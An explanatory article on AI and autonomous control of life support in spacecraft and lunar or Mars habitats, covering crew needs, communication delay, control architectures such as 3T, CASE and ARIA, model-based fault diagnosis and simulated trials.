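# AI control of spacecraft and planetary bases, and the safety case for unattended life support

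## Why distant crews need onboard control of life support

A life support system keeps the air, water, temperature and pressure inside a spacecraft or planetary base fit for people. NASA calls it the environmental control and life support system (ECLSS). Simple automatic controllers have long operated its valves and heaters. People on Earth do most of the rest. They watch the readings, plan the work, diagnose faults and tell the crew how to fix them. AI control of a spacecraft or base means moving that work to onboard software.

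The case for letting AI control life support is strongest for crews far from Earth, who cannot wait for mission control each time something breaks. But a life support failure can kill everyone aboard, so an agency needs evidence that the software is safe to run unattended. It is hard to determine how much evidence would be enough.

### What the equipment does and what one person needs

According to NASA's *Environmental Control and Life Support Systems (ECLSS)*, three linked systems provide most of the life support on the International Space Station. The Water Recovery System collects urine, cabin moisture and water from spacesuits, and runs them through filter beds and a catalytic reactor until the water's electrical conductivity shows that it is clean. The Oxygen Generation System uses electricity to split some of that water into oxygen and hydrogen. The Air Revitalization System removes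 trace pollutants and traps carbon dioxide in molecular sieves, which separate gases by the size of their molecules. A Sabatier reactor can then combine the carbon dioxide with the leftover hydrogen to make methane, which the station vents overboard, and water, which goes back to the crew. NASA's overview puts water recovery at about 90 per cent; ZME Science reports a later NASA figure of about 98 per cent.

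In *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions*, Ewert, Downs and Keener (2021) estimated the load that one astronaut places on this machinery, using a computer model of the body corrected against sweat measurements from 30 people. Their reference astronaut weighs 82 kg. In the table, the lower end of each of their ranges applies to missions of up to 30 days and the upper end to longer missions, on which crews exercise more. The water and food figures come from NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023), a brief on the agency's health standard for crewed vehicles, and a NASA fact sheet (2020).

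| One person, one day | Rough amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen breathed | 0.84–0.90 kg | Ewert and colleagues |
| Carbon dioxide exhaled | 1.01–1.08 kg | Ewert and colleagues |
| Water vapour from breath and skin | 2.3–2.5 kg | Ewert and colleagues |
| Heat given off | 12 MJ, or about 140 W on average | Ewert and colleagues |
| Drinking water | at least 2.5 litres | NASA |
| Water for drinking, food and washing | about a US gallon (3.8 litres) | NASA |
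| Food energy | 3,035 kcal | NASA |

These are averages, and the equipment has to handle the variation around them. The reference astronaut exhales 0.44 g of carbon dioxide a minute while asleep and 5.22 g a minute during hard aerobic exercise, about twelve times as much. Oxygen needs also vary with body size, from about 0.57 kg a day for a small crew member up to 1.08 kg for a large, very fit one, though Ewert and colleagues extrapolated the upper figure because they had few test subjects of that size.

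The functions also depend on one another. Making 0.84 kg of oxygen by splitting water uses about 0.95 kg of water, and the Sabatier reaction can return at most half of that. A fault in water recovery can therefore cause an oxygen shortage later. Losing electrical power is worse because it stops pumps, fans and oxygen cells at once. A common-cause failure is a single event or design error that disables several supposedly independent backups. For example, if two carbon dioxide removers share a power line, a fault in that line can stop both.

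NASA sets limits for the cabin as well as for the supplies. Total pressure must stay above 34.5 kPa and no higher than 103 kPa, which is slightly above normal sea-level pressure. Temperature must stay between 18 and 27 °C and relative humidity between 25 and 75 per cent. The partial pressure of carbon dioxide, meaning its share of the total pressure, may average no more than 3 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) over an hour. Oxygen has both a minimum and a maximum, because too little causes hypoxia and too much can damage the lungs and makes fire more likely.

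The time to effect is the time between a failure and the moment it harms the crew, and it varies widely between functions. Suppose the carbon dioxide remover stops in a cabin that holds 100 cubic metres of air and four people, who exhale roughly 170 g of carbon dioxide an hour. NASA's limit is 3 mmHg, or about 7 g per cubic metre at room temperature, so well-mixed air that started with no carbon dioxide would reach it in a little over four hours. A real cabin always contains some carbon dioxide, which shortens the time, but the limit is set for ordinary days and is well below the level of immediate danger. Oxygen runs down more slowly. The same four people would take about half a day to lower it from the top of NASA's target range to the bottom. A large hole in the hull or a leak of toxic coolant may leave the crew only minutes.

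### Who runs life support today

Flight controllers in Houston monitor and command the station's life support, power, cooling and communications. One console, ETHOS (environmental and thermal operating systems), handles the air, the water and the internal cooling loops. On 14 January 2015 an alarm suggested that ammonia, the poisonous fluid in the station's external cooling system, was leaking into the cabin. According to NASA, the ETHOS controller told the flight director to expect the crew to begin the emergency response while the controller checked the data. The crew protected themselves at once, as they had been trained to do, while controllers on the ground worked out that the alarm was false.

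*Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2019), a survey of NASA's own autonomy projects, sorts flight controllers' work into four jobs. Monitoring establishes the state of the spacecraft. Planning settles what it will do and when. Execution carries out the plan, one command or crew activity at a time, and confirms the result. Fault management determines whether something is wrong, what it is and what follows from it. Engineers also use the term fault detection, isolation and recovery, which means noticing that something has failed, finding which part, and restoring the function. According to Frank, NASA kept all this work on the ground for sixty years because it allowed a smaller crew, a simpler and lighter vehicle, and a cheaper mission.

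### What distance changes

Radio signals reach the Moon in a little over a second. They take roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, so a question and its answer take 8 to 48 minutes. This delay hardly affects the immediate response to an emergency, because crews put on masks without waiting for permission. But it slows diagnosis, which requires repeated exchanges. Ground controllers ask for a reading, the crew sends it, and the controllers ask for a valve to be closed and check the result. Ten such exchanges would take between 80 minutes and eight hours, and the carbon dioxide in the example above crosses its limit in about four hours.

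Contact can also fail altogether, for instance when a planet blocks the signal. Zaccarine (2024), in *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations*, treats a deep-space habitat and its crew as one system that must manage for finite periods without outside help, and adds that timely resupply becomes impractical. The crew therefore cannot count on getting a replacement part that is not already on board.

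There are too few astronauts to take over the ground's four jobs. Frank's example was Gateway, a station that NASA then planned to build near the Moon. It would have a crew of four, compared with six or more on the International Space Station. Frank argued that so small a crew could not do the work of the ground teams as well, and that the vehicle would have to do more.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Frank reports a test in a mock-up habitat in which crews and flight controllers worked through routine tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies under delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds (the Moon), 50 seconds (a near-Earth asteroid) and 300 seconds (Mars). Mental workload generally rose with the delay for both groups. Software for planning and fault management, together with better displays and communication rules, reduced it for both. The test measured workload and the difficulty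 of coordinating rather than safety, and 300 seconds is near the short end of the range of delays for Mars. The test also did not separate the software's share of the benefit from that of the new communication rules.

In *Space AI*, a broad survey, Wang (2025) argues that rigid pre-programmed behaviour will be as inadequate as manual control for many future missions. This is disputed. Software that handles only the faults on its list cannot respond sensibly to any other fault, but engineers can check the list item by item, which they cannot do with behaviour the software works out on the spot.

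Communication delay is a weak argument for onboard control at the Moon, because a person in Houston can still talk to the crew and send commands. In NASA's *What Is the Moon Base?*, operators on Earth drive the crew's lunar vehicles whenever no astronauts are there. The case for onboard control at a lunar base rests on small crews, interruptions to the link, and long periods when the base is unoccupied.

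### Four arrangements that "autonomy" covers

People use "autonomous" for systems that carry very different risks. The least risky is advisory software, which monitors data and suggests a diagnosis or plan but leaves every command to a person, so a bad suggestion does harm only if someone accepts it. Frank reports that astronauts using such software on the station over seven months managed a water-quality analyser successfully 88 per cent of the time. That figure measures the astronauts and the software together, so it doesn't give an error rate for the software alone.

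Software may instead act after a person consents. In another station demonstration that Frank describes, one operator action started a procedure that powered up a rack of experiments by issuing 59 commands while monitoring 236 data items. In such cases the operator approves the whole procedure rather than each command, so safety depends largely on writing and testing the procedure beforehand.

In supervisory monitoring, software acts by itself, and a person checks it periodically and steps in when needed. A crew asleep on the way to Mars would be in this position, with an alarm to wake them. The checks are less useful when a failure takes effect quickly. If someone checks the panel every eight hours, a carbon dioxide failure that takes four hours can run its full course between checks, leaving the crew dependent on the alarm. The alarm can fail for the same reason as the controller, for example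 when both read the same broken sensor.

The last case is the dormant habitat, which keeps running with no crew on board. A failure there endangers the equipment and the next crew, and nobody is present to make even a simple repair. Frank's group built software to run a simulated habitat of this kind. It scheduled 13 electrical loads, monitored 208 readings and could respond to 159 faults. The group tested it in eight scenarios built around a 55-minute eclipse. NASA required Gateway to operate without crew or ground contact for up to 21 days, about 550 times as long as that eclipse.

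Unattended operation means that software controls equipment without a person watching continuously, though someone may check at intervals or be called by an alarm. It covers control while the crew sleeps and while a habitat is dormant. Arrangements in which software advises a person or acts with their consent are not unattended as long as that person stays at the controls. Success in one arrangement is weak evidence of success in another. For example, a controller that has kept an empty habitat powered for months has not been tested with a crew that exercises, cooks, opens hatches and makes mistakes.

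### Terms for the software and for the evidence

A layered architecture divides control software into a slow planner, a middle layer that runs procedures and a fast layer that drives equipment. A cognitive architecture combines software parts for perceiving, remembering, planning, acting and communicating into one agent with a fixed structure. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that uses software tools to read data and issue commands over many steps. Designers can add to any of these a simple, well-tested fallback controller that takes over when the main one leaves its permitted limits. BioSim, an open-source life-support simulator that began as research at NASA's Johnson Space Center, lets researchers test such software without risking anyone.

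Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, for example that the software holds the hourly average carbon dioxide level at the sensor to 3 mmHg or less. Validation means checking that the specification and the system suit the real task and conditions. In weightlessness warm air does not rise, and NASA warns that pockets of carbon dioxide can form where the airflow is poor, including in sleeping quarters. A sensor across the cabin might read normal all night while a sleeping astronaut rebreathed stale air, so the design would be wrong even though the software passed verification.

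A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A case for software in a dormant habitat therefore does not show that the same software is safe when the habitat has four people aboard.

### Programmes in late 2026

NASA dropped its plan for Gateway in March 2026 in favour of a base on the lunar surface, as Vesti.bg's *НАСА обяви амбициозен план* and other outlets reported. CNN's *‘The most complicated launch campaign ever’* gives the next steps as a docking test in low Earth orbit in 2027 (Artemis III) and a crewed landing in 2028 (Artemis IV). NASA is sending robotic missions to the lunar south pole first and plans to install power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032. Habitats for long stays are planned for a later phase. The agency's student guide to the base gives no date for that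 phase, but ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026) reported an aim of permanent human presence by 2032. In November NASA announced awards for cargo landers, orbital transport, a nuclear-powered rover and surface infrastructure.

Companies are competing to replace the International Space Station. *The commercial space station competition finally begins* (Foust, 2026) lists four contenders, Axiom Space, Blue Origin, Starlab Space and Vast, and reports that NASA issued its final request for proposals on 9 October and expects to choose at least two companies by April 2027. NASA has since moved the proposal deadline from 8 to 14 December, according to UA.News' *Axiom sues Vast over NASA document*. Vast hopes to launch a small station, Haven-1, in 2027 for visits of about two weeks by up to four people, according to Exame's *Camas infláveis e minicérebros*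 (2026). Haven-1 would be dormant between visits, but controllers on the ground could still reach it without a long delay because it would be in low Earth orbit.

No agency or company appears to have publicly described a crewed craft whose software runs life support unattended. The International Space Station comes closest in moment-to-moment control, since automatic controllers run much of the equipment, but Houston watches them around the clock. In a July *Science News* column, *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) attributed the gap to AI not yet being intelligent enough to handle unknowns and keep travellers safe. Models change within months, so that judgment may not last. Even with a more capable controller, someone would still need to show how often it fails and what happens when it does before a crew depended on it.

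## How the proposed control software plans and acts

Running a habitat involves work on very different timescales. A pump may need adjusting every few seconds, starting an oxygen generator takes a sequence of steps, and preparing a spacewalk means planning days ahead. Early AI planners searched for a series of actions that would reach a goal, but Hexmoor and Kortenkamp recall that these planners could not react quickly enough when conditions changed. Later robots responded directly to their sensors, which made them fast, but they had trouble steering their reactions towards several long-range goals. In the late 1980s researchers began to combine planning and fast reaction in one system.

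3T, short for "three tiers", came out of that effort. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) presented it as a robot architecture with three levels of abstraction. NASA's Johnson Space Center then used it for life support, including a water recovery system that it ran around the clock for sixteen months (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003, *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*). Much of the later software for habitats borrows 3T's structure.

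### How 3T turns a goal into a command

The top tier, the planner, splits a goal into smaller goals until it reaches tasks for which the middle tier has procedures. The middle tier, the sequencer, holds a library of procedures and picks one that fits current conditions. The bottom tier, the skill manager, contains small routines written for particular pieces of hardware. Some, called skills, issue commands, while others, called events, monitor sensors and report when something has happened. All three tiers run at the same time, so the equipment keeps working while the planner is computing.

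Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues (2002), in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, set out the flow between tiers in five steps. Their software moved gases between a chamber with four people in it, a chamber of growing wheat and an incinerator that burned solid waste every four days. A day with an incineration shows how the steps fit together:

1. An engineer gives the planner its goals, such as burning the waste while keeping the wheat healthy. The planner builds a list of tasks in time order. One of them is to store enough oxygen from the wheat to feed the incinerator.
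2. When a task falls due, the planner passes it to the sequencer. Suppose the task is to supply the wheat with carbon dioxide.
3. The sequencer breaks the task into primitive actions. The gas can come from the crew's air, the incinerator's exhaust or a pressurised bottle, so the sequencer selects the best source available at that moment. The skill manager then sends the commands that open the right valves.
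4. Events report the measured effect, for example that carbon dioxide is rising in the plant chamber, and the sequencer records it.
5. The sequencer's record of success or failure goes up to the planner, which updates its own picture of the habitat and releases the next task.

A procedure in 3T therefore pairs each command with a check that the command worked, and every tier has a response if the check fails. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) calls this principle "cognizant failure". If a valve does not open, the skill manager notifies the sequencer, which tries another method, such as using the bottle. If no method works, the sequencer puts the equipment into a safe state, and the planner makes a new plan that works around the failure.

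None of this helps if the carbon dioxide sensor sticks at a normal value, because all three tiers use the same reading.

Engineers can also step in at any level. Schreckenghost and colleagues let them suspend a single procedure or all automatic commands to a subsystem, for instance to stop the software from injecting carbon dioxide while someone was working in the plant chamber. The software kept monitoring during manual control, so its records still matched the equipment when it took over again. Biswas and colleagues add that engineers can change or add procedures while the sequencer is running. This is convenient during a long mission, but the software in control may then differ from the version that was tested.

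The planner depends on a description of the equipment that people write in advance. *Planner-Based Control of Advanced Life Support Systems* (Muscettola, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 2005) gives a simple description of a water tank, with a target level and a margin on either side. If the target is 500 litres and the margin is 20, the planner may use the action "increase flow" whenever the level is below 480 litres, and "decrease flow" whenever it is above 520. Between those levels it leaves the tank alone. The paper notes that this description covers only normal operation. If the pipe is blocked, "increase flow" is still the only action available for a low tank, and it will not help. A full description would also need entries for the blockage and its remedy.

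Muscettola and colleagues thought routine control of life support was well within reach by 2005. They were less satisfied with how earlier systems, including 3T, handled several interacting subsystems at once, and wrote that these systems could not demonstrate effective recovery from significant anomalies. Their design, IDEA (Intelligent Distributed Execution Architecture), replaces the separate methods for separate tiers with agents that each use one planner for everything. The planner runs whenever a message arrives or a timer goes off. It updates its plan, sends any commands that are due, sets the next timer and stops. Engineers then have only one kind of model to check, but the planner must finish within a fixed time on every cycle, even when something urgent has just gone wrong.

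### CASE and its demonstration plan

In 2018 TRACLabs, a Texas company that builds software for NASA, presented CASE, a "cognitive architecture for space exploration". CASE keeps the layering and planner of 3T, which Bonasso had helped design. Bonasso, Hart and colleagues describe the architecture's five main parts in *CASE*.

The planner chooses and orders activities. PRIDE, the second part of the software, stores and runs the procedures that carry them out. A procedure can mix automatic steps with steps for a person, so an astronaut and the software can work through the same one. *Ontological Models To Support Planning Operations* describes a tool that procedure writers can use to add the information the planner needs. The crew, the planner and the program that executes the procedure can then all use a single version, which removes one source of inconsistency between them.

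The third part is the ontology, a formal database of what exists on the base and how the items are related. One entry might record that a certain power converter is attached to a certain cold plate. It also contains rules, for example that when a container moves, everything in it moves too. Bonasso and colleagues call the ontology CASE's long-term memory. PRIDE updates it as procedures run, and the planner reads it when building a plan.

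Keeping such a database accurate is hard. According to *Ontological Models To Support Space Operations*, the states of objects are too numerous and change too often to enter by hand, and much of the data is in other systems. If an astronaut lends a colleague a tool without telling anyone, the database becomes wrong. TRACLabs has also looked into adding physical limits and flight rules (NASA's standing operational constraints) to the ontology, so that the planner could reject a plan that broke one.

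The fourth part, the dialogue manager, lets the crew ask questions, start procedures and add or delete goals in ordinary language. It matches their words against phrase patterns attached to items in the ontology. For example, "Where is Rover-1?" fits a pattern for requests about location. If someone asks about "the rover" and the base has two, the dialogue manager lists both and asks which one the person means. It cannot match a request about something missing from the ontology. The last part, the process manager, starts the other programs and restarts any that fail.

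The demonstration takes place on a simulated planetary base with a crew of six, solar panels, batteries, rovers and two-armed robots that make electrical connections. BioSim supplies the life support. A user picks the tasks and assigns people to them, and the planner returns a plan of ten tasks:

| Tasks | Who | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Power one of the habitat's converter units, which pass on battery power | Nancy | at once |
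| Charge a rover, then guide it to two places | Sally | at once |
| Close switches to power the thermal control system, then activate it | Nancy | after the converter unit has power |
| Close switches to power the carbon dioxide removal system | Mike | after the converter unit has power |
| Activate the carbon dioxide removal system | James, the only one qualified | after Mike finishes |

The user checks the plan on screen and clicks once to start it. CASE then runs the plan to the end by itself, except where a procedure pauses for a step reserved for a person. If a robot has trouble gripping a switch, for example, a crew member adjusts its grasp on screen, marks the step complete and lets the automation continue. When a task is ready, the planner sends it to a small linking program, which starts the matching PRIDE procedure. When the procedure finishes, the linking program notifies the planner,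 which marks the task as done, moves the timeline forward and sends out the next tasks that are ready.

The demonstration tests coordination more than life support control. The difficult part is scheduling four people, a rover and several power connections in a workable order. Once the carbon dioxide system is on, lower-level control software keeps the air within limits, and the plan does not test that software in any detail. *This HAL 9000-Inspired AI Simulation Kept Its Virtual Astronauts Alive* (Choi, 2018) reported that CASE went on to manage a simulated base for about four hours.

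### Consent, and what programming rules out

Choi also reported that CASE's main safety rule is to carry out a plan only after sharing it with people and getting their consent. The rule was a response to HAL 9000, the computer that inspired CASE and that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

In the demonstration, the user consents by clicking once to start all ten tasks. This is reasonable when the user has seen the plan and stays nearby, as with the space station procedure that one operator action started. But CASE's planner may replan after any update, and Bonasso told Choi that it can reschedule automatically after gas leaks, broken motors or dust storms. Bonasso and colleagues describe no second approval for the revised plan. If CASE needs one, a sleeping crew can delay the response to a fault, and a dormant habitat has nobody to ask. Without a second approval, CASE would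 be following a plan that the crew had not approved.

A designer could avoid this by having the crew approve a short list of protective actions in advance, such as switching to a spare carbon dioxide remover. CASE could take those actions at any time but would still need approval for everything else. Somebody would still have to decide which actions belonged on the list and show that each was safe in every state the habitat might be in.

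Bonasso told Choi that colleagues and NASA counterparts were not worried about CASE getting out of control, because "it can't do anything it's not programmed to do". This is true in the sense that people wrote the procedures that are the planner's smallest actions, and people posted its goals. CASE cannot invent a new command for a valve, and it has no aim of its own that could conflict with the crew's. Engineers can print out and check every procedure. Bonasso's claim is a good answer to the worry that the software will turn on the astronauts.

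But most software accidents do not look like that. The claim covers each procedure separately, and the planner combines them. The ten tasks in the demonstration can finish in 2,400 different orders, even if every chain of tasks keeps its own order. Nearly all of these are probably harmless, since guiding a rover has little to do with cooling a habitat. But the tasks share a power supply, and two procedures that are safe one at a time might overload it together, which checking them one by one would miss.

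Correct instructions can also do harm when the facts they rely on are wrong. Bonasso and colleagues give an example from their own system. After a restart, CASE begins its plan again from the top, so on a real base it would try to activate life support equipment that was already running. The procedure would fail, and so would the plan, even though CASE had done only what its programmers told it to. The claim also doesn't cover inaction. A controller that freezes while carbon dioxide builds up has done nothing outside its program, but the crew is still in danger.

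The claim would be weaker if CASE learned. Bonasso told The London Economic, a British news site, that the team hoped to have CASE watch and memorise the activities at a practice base to learn how to run one. A procedure that CASE had copied from a crew would be in its program only in a loose sense. The recording might not capture the crew's reason for a step, or might include a shortcut that was safe only that day. The original claim would still hold if engineers read every learned procedure before allowing CASE to use it.

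### Diagnosis from a model of the equipment

A procedure lists what to do but includes little about how the equipment behaves. Model-based diagnosis software uses a model of that behaviour to calculate what the sensors should read if everything is working, and looks for a fault when the real readings differ.

The cabin from the previous section makes a simple example. It holds 100 cubic metres of air, and four people exhale about 170 g of carbon dioxide an hour. Let V be the volume, G the rate at which the crew produces carbon dioxide and R the rate at which the equipment removes it. The concentration then changes at the rate

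(G − R) / V.

If the remover is keeping up, R equals G and the concentration stays constant. If the sensor instead shows the concentration rising by 0.5 g per cubic metre every hour, carbon dioxide is building up at 50 g an hour, so the remover must be taking out only 120 g an hour. The software reports a fault when the gap between the expected and measured values, called the residual, stays above some threshold for long enough.

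The software's wait should depend on the time to effect. This fault would need about 14 hours to bring clean air up to NASA's limit, so the software can take an hour or two to make sure. A complete stoppage leaves only about four hours, so a long wait would use up much of the time available for a repair.

The model also has to account for the crew. One astronaut doing half an hour of hard aerobic exercise adds around 135 g more carbon dioxide than usual to the cabin, while the fault adds only 25 g in the same time. Software without data on the exercise would misdiagnose a severe failure of the remover. Biswas and colleagues therefore gave their controllers estimates of crew activity from the daily schedule, which become less accurate when the crew departs from it.

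Detecting a problem is easier than finding its cause. Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues, in *HabSim-HMS*, describe a simulated lunar habitat whose health management software uses a dependency matrix for this. The matrix lists possible faults against tests and records which tests each fault would cause to fail. A small invented one for carbon dioxide removal could look like this:

| Fault | Carbon dioxide reading rises | Blower current abnormal | Flow in outlet line low |
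|---|---|---|---|
| Blower breaks down | yes | yes | yes |
| Outlet line is blocked | yes | no | yes |
| Carbon dioxide sensor drifts upwards | yes | no | no |

The software compares the pattern of failed tests with the rows of the table. Each row is different, so the software can identify any one of the three faults when it occurs alone. Two faults at once are harder to identify. A blocked line together with a drifting sensor produces the same pattern as a blocked line alone, so the software would find the blockage and miss the sensor fault. Faults that are not in the table are worse. If a storage tank leaked carbon dioxide into the cabin, the reading would rise while the blower and the outlet line stayed normal. That pattern matches a drifting sensor, so the software would diagnose a sensor fault even though the carbon dioxide level was really rising.

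Adding rows and tests helps, but the matrix grows quickly. Ten components that can each be working or broken already have 1,024 combinations. Krishnan and colleagues say that single, centralised health management systems fail in complex habitats for this reason. Their design detects faults inside each subsystem, and a central program combines the results and schedules repairs, which use up spare parts that are hard to replace.

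Software can use a model to control equipment as well as to diagnose it. Biswas and colleagues describe controllers, written by a team at Vanderbilt University, that simulate a short stretch of the future for each possible setting and choose the one with the best score. The score is a weighted sum of quantities such as tank levels and power use. One set of controllers runs the individual machines, another balances the machines within air or water recovery, and a supervisor above them makes sure that supplies last until the end of the mission. Biswas and colleagues concluded that neither this design nor 3T was enough by itself. 3T had no model of how the equipment changes over time, so it could not use scarce resources efficiently. The Vanderbilt controllers had no procedures for special jobs such as recovering from a fault, and gave the crew no meaningful way to interact with them.

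They proposed a combination and illustrated it with an invented fault on a 90-day lunar mission. The carbon dioxide remover begins to draw more power than it should. Its controller compensates by lowering the heater temperature a little and adjusting the blower and pump. By day ten the remover is still drifting, and the diagnostic software has found a restriction in its output line and a leak in one of its drying beds. The problem moves up through the tiers to the planner, which schedules a two-day repair and postpones a spacewalk from day eighteen to day twenty, because one of the people doing the repair is also needed for the spacewalk.

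The mission commander then rejects the new plan. The spacewalk includes a communications experiment that depends on the positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun, and nobody had put that constraint into the planner. The planner then makes another plan that keeps the spacewalk on its original date, allows no crew exercise until the spacewalk is over, and schedules the repair afterwards.

The example supports requiring human consent. The planner worked as programmed but reached the wrong answer, and a person caught the error because they had information the software lacked. The example also shows a risk that Biswas and colleagues do not discuss. The final plan keeps a leaking carbon dioxide remover in service for about another week to protect an experiment. That may be sensible, but it depends on how fast the leak could get worse, which the scenario does not estimate. The early compensation is also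 risky, because a controller that corrects for a small fault makes the fault harder for anyone else to see.

NASA later built a similar working prototype for Gateway, the lunar station it has since dropped. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes the prototype, which joined a planner, an execution system and fault management software. The work concentrated on replanning after faults, and its test cases centred on an engine firing that could fail at different times and for different reasons.

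### ARIA and language models that advise

Some designs for Mars habitats would recycle air and water with algae, plants and bacteria. These organisms are difficult to describe with the equations that model-based diagnosis needs, and they can behave in ways that a fixed list of faults does not anticipate. *ARIA* (Autonomous Reasoning and Intervention Architecture, 2026) proposes keeping classical fault detection and adding LLM agents to help with these problems.

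ARIA has five layers. Conventional software still monitors the sensors for faults. Specialised agents assess how serious each anomaly is and how likely it is to spread to other subsystems. A large language model coordinates the agents using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The crew receives a ranked list of possible actions in ordinary language. A person must confirm any action, and no output from the language model goes directly to the hardware.

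ARIA is therefore much closer to an adviser than CASE is. CASE asks for approval and then issues commands until the plan ends. The crew would have to act on each of ARIA's suggestions, so even if ARIA worked perfectly, it could not run life support while everyone slept.

The evidence for ARIA is a hypothetical case in which the carbon dioxide remover is degrading while the acidity of an algae tank goes out of control. The habitat is cut off from Earth, and each message will take 19 minutes to arrive once contact returns. ARIA finds one intervention that deals with both problems. With it, carbon dioxide in the cabin is projected to peak at 6.4 mmHg, below the 7.6 mmHg that the proposal takes as the threshold for impaired thinking, and the algae survive. Without it, the algae are projected to die before contact resumes.

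These figures come from a model rather than from measurements, and the designers chose the faults, the cabin equations and the behaviour of the unaided crew. They think a tired crew working under time pressure would be unlikely to find the combined intervention, which is plausible, but they did not test this with a crew. Even in the successful outcome, the projected peak is more than twice NASA's hourly limit, which might be tolerable in a short emergency, depending on how long the peak lasted.

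A design paper like this can show which paths lead from the software to the equipment, so a reader can check that ARIA's language model is not on any of them. It can also show whether the design has a way to handle a known kind of fault. A worked case can expose a missing piece before anyone builds the system, as the commander's experiment did for Biswas and colleagues. The paper cannot give a failure rate, because the system has not yet run. Nor can it show that a model of the cabin matches a real cabin, or that the faults in the example are the ones that will happen.

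Keeping the language model from controlling the valves removes one danger, but a person can still act on its bad advice. A crew handling two faults at once, with no contact with Earth, would struggle to spot a confident mistake. Mistakes are also likely in that situation. *Context Aware AI Assistant and AR Interface for Lunar Extravehicular Activity* (2026), about a spacewalk assistant, warns that a language model's reasoning can diverge from the real state of the equipment when several faults occur together or readings are close to a limit. ARIA's example involves both conditions. To address this problem, the spacewalk assistant's designers give the model structured data about the current state and break its answers into small steps, each with a way to verify it.

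Wang asks for similar life support software that shows how confident it is, degrades gracefully after faults and leaves high-consequence decisions to the operator. Confidence figures would help only if they were accurate, which the designers would have to test. A stronger safeguard would be to run each suggested action through an ordinary simulation of the habitat and discard any that broke a limit before the crew saw it. This would catch suggestions that contradicted the simulation's model of the equipment, but not those based on an error the model shared.

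Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle to running such software without help from Earth. The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) notes that language models are becoming practical on local processors. Reasoning still takes time, however. In *LLMSat* (2024), a design for a spacecraft run by an LLM agent, each extra reasoning step requires another call to the model, and taking fewer steps tends to make answers less accurate. The software would have hours to reason about a slow fault in the carbon dioxide remover, but less time to respond to a hull breach.

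### Whether "cognitive" adds anything to "layered"

CASE and 3T have similar layers, but TRACLabs calls only CASE a cognitive architecture in its account of the system. Bonasso and colleagues use the term for an arrangement of software parts that, separately or together, can perceive, acquire knowledge, solve problems and communicate in language. They also describe CASE's planning and execution system as layered control. By their definition, CASE is a cognitive architecture because it adds a dialogue manager and an ontology to what 3T already had.

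Other leading researchers expect more of a cognitive architecture. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) reports that John Laird thinks it must develop over time and use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks, while Ron Sun wants it to model the processes of the human mind as well as the behaviour. CASE does neither in any strong sense. It updates its record of where things are but does not learn new ways of doing things, and its designers were trying to run a base, not explain human thought.

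In practice the field uses the term "cognitive architecture" more loosely. Kotseruba and Tsotsos include 3T among the 84 architectures in their review and describe it as mainly symbolic, meaning it works with explicit facts and rules. Such systems are good at planning and reasoning but cope less well with changing surroundings, and people have to build up their knowledge by hand. Both points fit CASE. LLMSat uses the term differently, to mean how the designers prompt the language model, for example whether the model reasons step by step before acting.

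So the word gives little information about what a system can do, and none about how reliable it is. "Layered" is more useful to someone assessing safety, because a test can show whether the bottom layer keeps the air within limits if the planner stops. There is some reason to think it can in 3T, since the Johnson team ran a water processor for 450 days using only the sequencer and the skills. To find out for CASE, the designers would need to stop the planner and the dialogue manager while the carbon dioxide remover was running and watch what happened to the air.

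## Trials in simulated habitats

CASE's designers, Bonasso and colleagues, have run part of that test by deliberately killing its programs one at a time. When they killed the ontology, the process manager shut down the planner and the linking programs, restarted the ontology, and then restarted the others. When they killed the process manager, a duplicate restarted it. CASE recovered each time, but they report no recovery times and no air readings from while the planner was off.

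Researchers have tested life support controllers in simulated habitats for more than twenty years, partly because simulations put no crew at risk and testing on real equipment is slow. The results of these trials depend as much on the simulator as on the controller.

### What BioSim calculates

Several of the trials used BioSim, which simulates the hardware and the crew so that people can compare ways of controlling life support before anyone builds a full test (Kortenkamp and Bell, 2003, *Simulating Advanced Life Support Systems for Integrated Controls Research*). TRACLabs' project web page, *BioSim*, lists work with it ranging from machine learning to reliability analysis.

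BioSim divides a habitat into modules that consume some resources and produce others. The crew module consumes oxygen, water and food and produces carbon dioxide, dirty water and solid waste, in amounts that depend on each person's size and current activity. The water module recovers 85 per cent of the dirty water with a filter and the rest with an evaporator, which uses more energy. BioSim does not model the valves and pumps inside these machines. It advances one hour at a time, and each module calculates its new state from the other modules' state an hour earlier.

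A controller reads simulated sensors and sets flows and power levels through simulated actuators, with no direct access to the true state. The user can add random error to both sensors and actuators. The user can also introduce malfunctions, which are temporary or permanent and have low, medium or high severity. For example, a high-severity temporary fault in the drinking water store is a large leak, and a low-severity permanent fault in the power supply is the loss of a small part of a solar array. Several malfunctions can happen at once. The controller has to detect them and schedule a crew member to make repairs. If a repair is impossible, it has to ration what is left, for instance by giving the crops less water so that the crew has enough.

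In 2003 BioSim could simulate about 200 hours per second on one desktop computer. Kortenkamp and Bell got that speed by leaving out details, some of which affect safety. BioSim advances in one-hour steps, so a hull breach that kills in minutes would begin and end within a single step. It also gives the whole crew cabin one mixture of gases, so it cannot simulate stale air collecting around a sleeping astronaut. The default cabin holds about 1,550 cubic metres, more than fifteen times as much as the cabin in the earlier carbon dioxide example. With the carbon dioxide remover switched off, four people would take more than 60 hours to raise the carbon dioxide in clean air to NASA's limit, compared with about four hours in the smaller cabin.

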